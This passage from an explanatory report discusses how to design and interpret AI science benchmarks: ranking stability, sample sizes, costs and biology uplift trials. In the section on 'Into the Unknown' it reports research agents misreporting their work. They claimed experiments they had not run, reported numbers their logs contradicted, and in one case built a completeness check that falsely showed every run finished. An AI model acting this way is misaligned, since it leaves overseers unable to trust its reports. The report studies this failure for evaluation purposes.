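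Any claim that models cannot do a task also needs a date. When work began on the original GeneBench, GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored below 5%. By the time OpenAI released GeneBench-Pro, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of GeneBench-Pro. The two figures come from different versions of the benchmark, so the exact increase is uncertain, but anyone who concluded from the earlier result that models could not do this kind of analysis would soon have been wrong. The Institute's finding on plasmids likewise covers models released up to October 2025.

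### Whether variety makes rankings unstable

If different types of task favour different models, adding variety could make an overall ranking less reliable. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found such a trade-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They treated a benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark diverse when its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive when changes that should be irrelevant alter the overall ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were more sensitive.

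When models are compared by their average rank across tasks, adding a weaker model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A has the better average rank. Now add a weaker model, C, which comes last on those three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A is now first on three tasks and third on two, for an average rank of 1.8. B is second on three and first on two, for an average of 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed. If A had beaten B on all five tasks, adding a third model could not have reversed their order.

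Sixty translation tasks would probably give a more stable ranking than a mixture of translation, analysis and plasmid design, because they would leave out the work on which the models' order changes. A scientist who needs help with all three would need a benchmark that includes them, even if its ranking is less stable.

Publishing a separate score for each type of task, instead of a single ranking, avoids much of the problem. In the example with files and text, one laboratory could use a table of four scores to choose A and another could use it to choose B, both for good reasons. If one model leads on every type that matters to a reader, the reader can call it better without choosing weights.

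Skill profiles also suffer from small samples. LabBench reports scores on ten skills. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each lead on five, and their overall scores are 40.8% and 40.5%. GPT-6 Astra leads by 52% to 43% on core decisions, a difference of two criteria out of 23. Claude's lead on combining evidence, 53% to 47%, is also a difference of two criteria, out of 36. Each agent ran only once per task, so another run could easily reverse either lead. The profile is much better evidence that all the agents are weak at experiment design, where the best agent met 9% of the 70 criteria.

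A finer profile also shows more differences that are due to chance. LifeSciBench has 49 combinations of workflow and domain, and its five models form ten pairs, which makes 490 possible comparisons. If no real differences existed and a reader tested each comparison at the usual 5% false-positive rate, about 25 would appear to show a real difference. An evaluator can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which few types of task to compare and writing enough tasks for each.

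### Narrow strengths that an average hides

A broad average is especially unsuitable for a government body that worries about misuse. Suppose that 5 of 750 tasks concern a dangerous procedure, and a new model's success rate on them rises from 10% to 90% while its other scores stay the same. The overall average rises by about half a percentage point. The margin of error on that change could easily be several times larger, so a report that gave only the average would show no detectable progress.

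If an evaluator publishes only the average score, testing more fields makes a dangerous ability in one field harder to see, because each new field reduces the weight of the dangerous one. But variety also helps evaluators find unexpected abilities, which a team will miss if it tests only the procedures already on its list. To detect both, a team can spread some tasks across many fields and keep a separate set of tasks that closely tests each procedure of serious concern.

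A low average score, even across hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields, cannot show that a model is unable to carry out a particular dangerous procedure. To show that, the agency would need to have the model attempt the procedure and close variants of it many times, because a model that fails with one method may succeed with another.

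## Fewer, longer tasks and studies with users

The $180,000 that would pay for 40 expert-written tasks in ten fields could instead pay for a few realistic research projects. The main argument for projects is that the steps of research depend on one another. Suppose a project has 14 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete about 49% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete about 23%. The two agents would score five points apart on a benchmark of single steps, although one would complete about twice as many projects.

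During a long project, an agent can fix an earlier mistake, or overlook it and build on it for hours. A short task ends before either can happen. Even a realistic project leaves out the model's user, who may ask the wrong question or miss a bad answer. Measuring these errors requires a study with real users.

### Fifteen open problems

Young-Jun Lee and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects in *Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, chose 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, they proposed an unpublished follow-up that they thought would merit publication if done well. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. An agent received the paper, its code and data, and a list of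 requirements, and had no time limit. It had to produce a follow-up paper with the code and logs behind it.

Nobody had done these projects, so there were no answers to grade against. The scientists described what a successful follow-up would need, Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. For example, one draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version required improvement on at least four.

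To pass, a submission had to be honest, include everything the instructions required, and reach the scientist's standard for success. The team ran nine agents on all 15 problems, and each submission took about 14 hours on average. None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

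| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check | Integrity items passed | Other rubric items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 54% to 67% | 44% to 71% |

The total of zero makes the agents look worse than the individual items do, because a single failed item failed the whole submission. If a rubric had 20 items and failures were independent, an agent that passed 84% of items would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. Many of the failures also concerned records rather than science. The autograder found inadequate files or records in 128 submissions, such as a missing plan that the agent should have written before running its tests, and missed scientific targets in 83.

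The agents' failures are the strongest evidence for using long projects. The team read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of its launch program. It then built a completeness check from that program's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported that all 41 experimental runs had finished. A short task would probably not have exposed this mistake, because the agent had to write the plan, forget part of it and later trust its own check.

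To test the autograder, the team asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review three anonymous submissions each. The autograder agreed with all 41 of their judgements about whether a submission had achieved its goal. Averaged over papers, it agreed with 80% of the major weaknesses that the rubrics covered, and with 69% of the covered comments on scientific quality and impact. This is good evidence that the failures were real, but weaker evidence that the autograder would recognise a success, because no submission passed the full rubric for its research goal. GPT-6 Astra was both the autograder and the best agent. The reviews could not show whether it favoured its own papers, because they covered only papers by three other agents.

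### Why 135 submissions are not 135 tasks

An agent that fails all 15 problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence, if we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones. The 135 submissions are not independent, because if a problem is unusually hard, or its rubric contains an impossible requirement, all nine agents will fail it for the same reason. Counting each submission as a separate task would wrongly lower the limit to about 2%.

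Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' results on the same problem. The 135 submissions then carry roughly as much information about the agents' average success rate as this many independent ones:

135 / (1 + 8ρ)

The submissions are equivalent to 27 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and to 15 if it is 1, in which case the other eight agents add no information. Even with no correlation, the 2% limit would apply to the average of the nine agents, and the best agent could do much better. The 15 problems are not fully independent either, since one scientist contributed to three of the papers.

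### Twenty published studies

A long project is easier to grade when it is based on a published study, because the results already exist. For *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), Edison Scientific turned 20 computational biology papers into tasks. The agent receives a research objective, a general plan of the methods and an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data. It must produce 4 to 14 outputs per study (138 in total), such as a table of genes whose activity changed, and a program compares each output with the published version.

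When Edison released the benchmark in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 48%. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, so testing a typical model on the full set costs about $860. The most expensive attempt ran for 24 hours and cost $525.

These results offer only limited support for the argument that errors multiply over a long project. Across the 13 models, outputs made directly from the raw data scored 30% on average, and those that needed three or more stages scored 24%. If every stage had an independent 30% chance of success, outputs that needed three stages would score about 3%. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of outputs come partly from different studies and processing raw data is itself a long job. Still, it suggests that most failures happen early, and that agents that get the first stage right often manage the later ones.

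The tasks support a narrower claim than Koch's conclusion that agents are approaching the ability to do computational work on the scale of complete research studies. Sixteen of the 20 tasks use data on gene activity, and the agent never has to choose the question or the main methods. Edison had to specify the methods because a valid alternative could produce different outputs and lose points. With a score of 48%, the agent reproduced about half of the outputs but did not necessarily complete half of the studies.

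Twenty tasks are too few to rank the leading models. By the end of November, the top ten models on the leaderboard of Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) scored between 46.0% and 52.3%. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between models, the difference between any two of these models has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Eight AI research tasks

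*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses only eight tasks to measure how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on one chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task serves as the baseline. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

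Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it chose experiments more efficiently than the best of the experts. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, even though the model ran six times on each of the seven tasks it accepted (it refused the eighth). Multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. If nearly all of it did, estimating the multiplier to within about 25% would take roughly nine times as many tasks, or about 70.

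Adding tasks like these is expensive. Each took about 30 hours to design, and an expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay and computing. If each expert made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000, more than the budget in the earlier example. Having three experts attempt each of 70 tasks would cost about $1.9 million. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so most of the expense is for the human comparison.

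Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated from the eight tasks that the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put this rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this extrapolation naive because it assumes that models' judgement improves as fast in leading AI laboratories as it does on quick, easily scored problems that fit on one chip.

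They did test part of that assumption by withholding the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research. The multipliers of two Claude models roughly halved. The drops were similar, so there was no sign that the trend would be slower under these conditions, but a test of two models on four tasks could easily miss a difference. The trend also depends on the measure. The models' final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no significant acceleration.

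### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants worked alone on five tasks related to producing viruses, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

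The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

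So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the group without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, they estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

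Written tests had suggested a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models got over 17% of the answers right on computer-based biology tests, compared with about 5% for novices without them, a ratio of about 3.4. This ratio is larger than the laboratory result partly because more than half of the people without models succeeded at growing cells, so that rate could not have risen by more than a factor of 1.8. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) have no such limit, and models multiplied them by about 4.2 on the written tests and 1.8 at growing cells.

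Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' advice was often bad, so novices' lack of hands-on skill may not fully explain why the models didn't help them more. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they examined participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with a choice of materials and method that required no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with access to models as requesting the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Twelve succeeded, or 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56.

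The trial was therefore misleading about why people failed until someone looked at each step separately. A written task about choosing materials could have found the same weakness in a day, and evaluators could have repeated it for every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If the newest models had improved by the time Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, its answer was already out of date, at least for this step.

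Hong and colleagues do not give the cost of the trial, but participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials and staff. The same money would buy about 225 expert-written tasks at $2,000 each. The trial covered five tasks from one area of biology, compared with 100 tasks in OpenAI's BioBasicsBench.

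Usage logs, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic analysed, are cheaper and cover far more fields. But they don't include a randomly assigned group of scientists working without a model, so it is hard to tell how much of a scientist's progress the model caused.

### Splitting long tasks into graded parts

Grading the parts of a long project separately provides more information per project. On *Into the Unknown*, all nine agents scored zero overall, but the best agent's item score was about 40 points higher than the worst agent's. In *BixBench3*, the separate outputs show where an analysis went wrong.

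LabBench gives an idea of how much precision this adds. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the 406 criteria across the benchmark's 20 laboratory decisions, and Reilly and colleagues give a 95% interval of 34% to 48%, a margin of about 7 points. At a similar score, the margin would be about 21 points with 20 pass-or-fail results and about 5 with 406 independent criteria. The graded parts therefore gave about as much precision as 190 independent pass-or-fail results, far more than 20 but fewer than half of 406.

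This extra precision applies only to the average share of criteria met, not to how often an agent would get a whole decision right. It also adds no coverage, because all 406 criteria come from the same 20 decisions. Similarly, splitting a gene-activity study into ten outputs does not test chemistry. Grading the parts can also hide failures that long projects are meant to reveal, such as an agent completing nearly every step and then reporting work it never did. This is another reason to publish pass rates alongside average points.

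Broad sets of tasks are better for estimating a model's typical performance across science, finding the fields where it is weak and checking each new release. Long projects are better for testing whether an agent can keep to a plan, notice its own errors and report its work honestly. Finding out whether a model helps a particular group of people do a particular job requires a study with those people, and it makes sense to reserve such studies for the few jobs where the answer matters most.

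An evaluator can add some depth without giving up much breadth. In the $180,000 example, setting aside a fifth of the money ($36,000) would raise the standard error of the broad score from 6.1 points to 6.8. That sum would pay for about 40 typical model tests on *BixBench3*, whose tasks Edison has already written and released. Some of it could pay specialists to read the failed runs and turn the mistakes into short tasks for the next model. It would not be enough for a laboratory trial.
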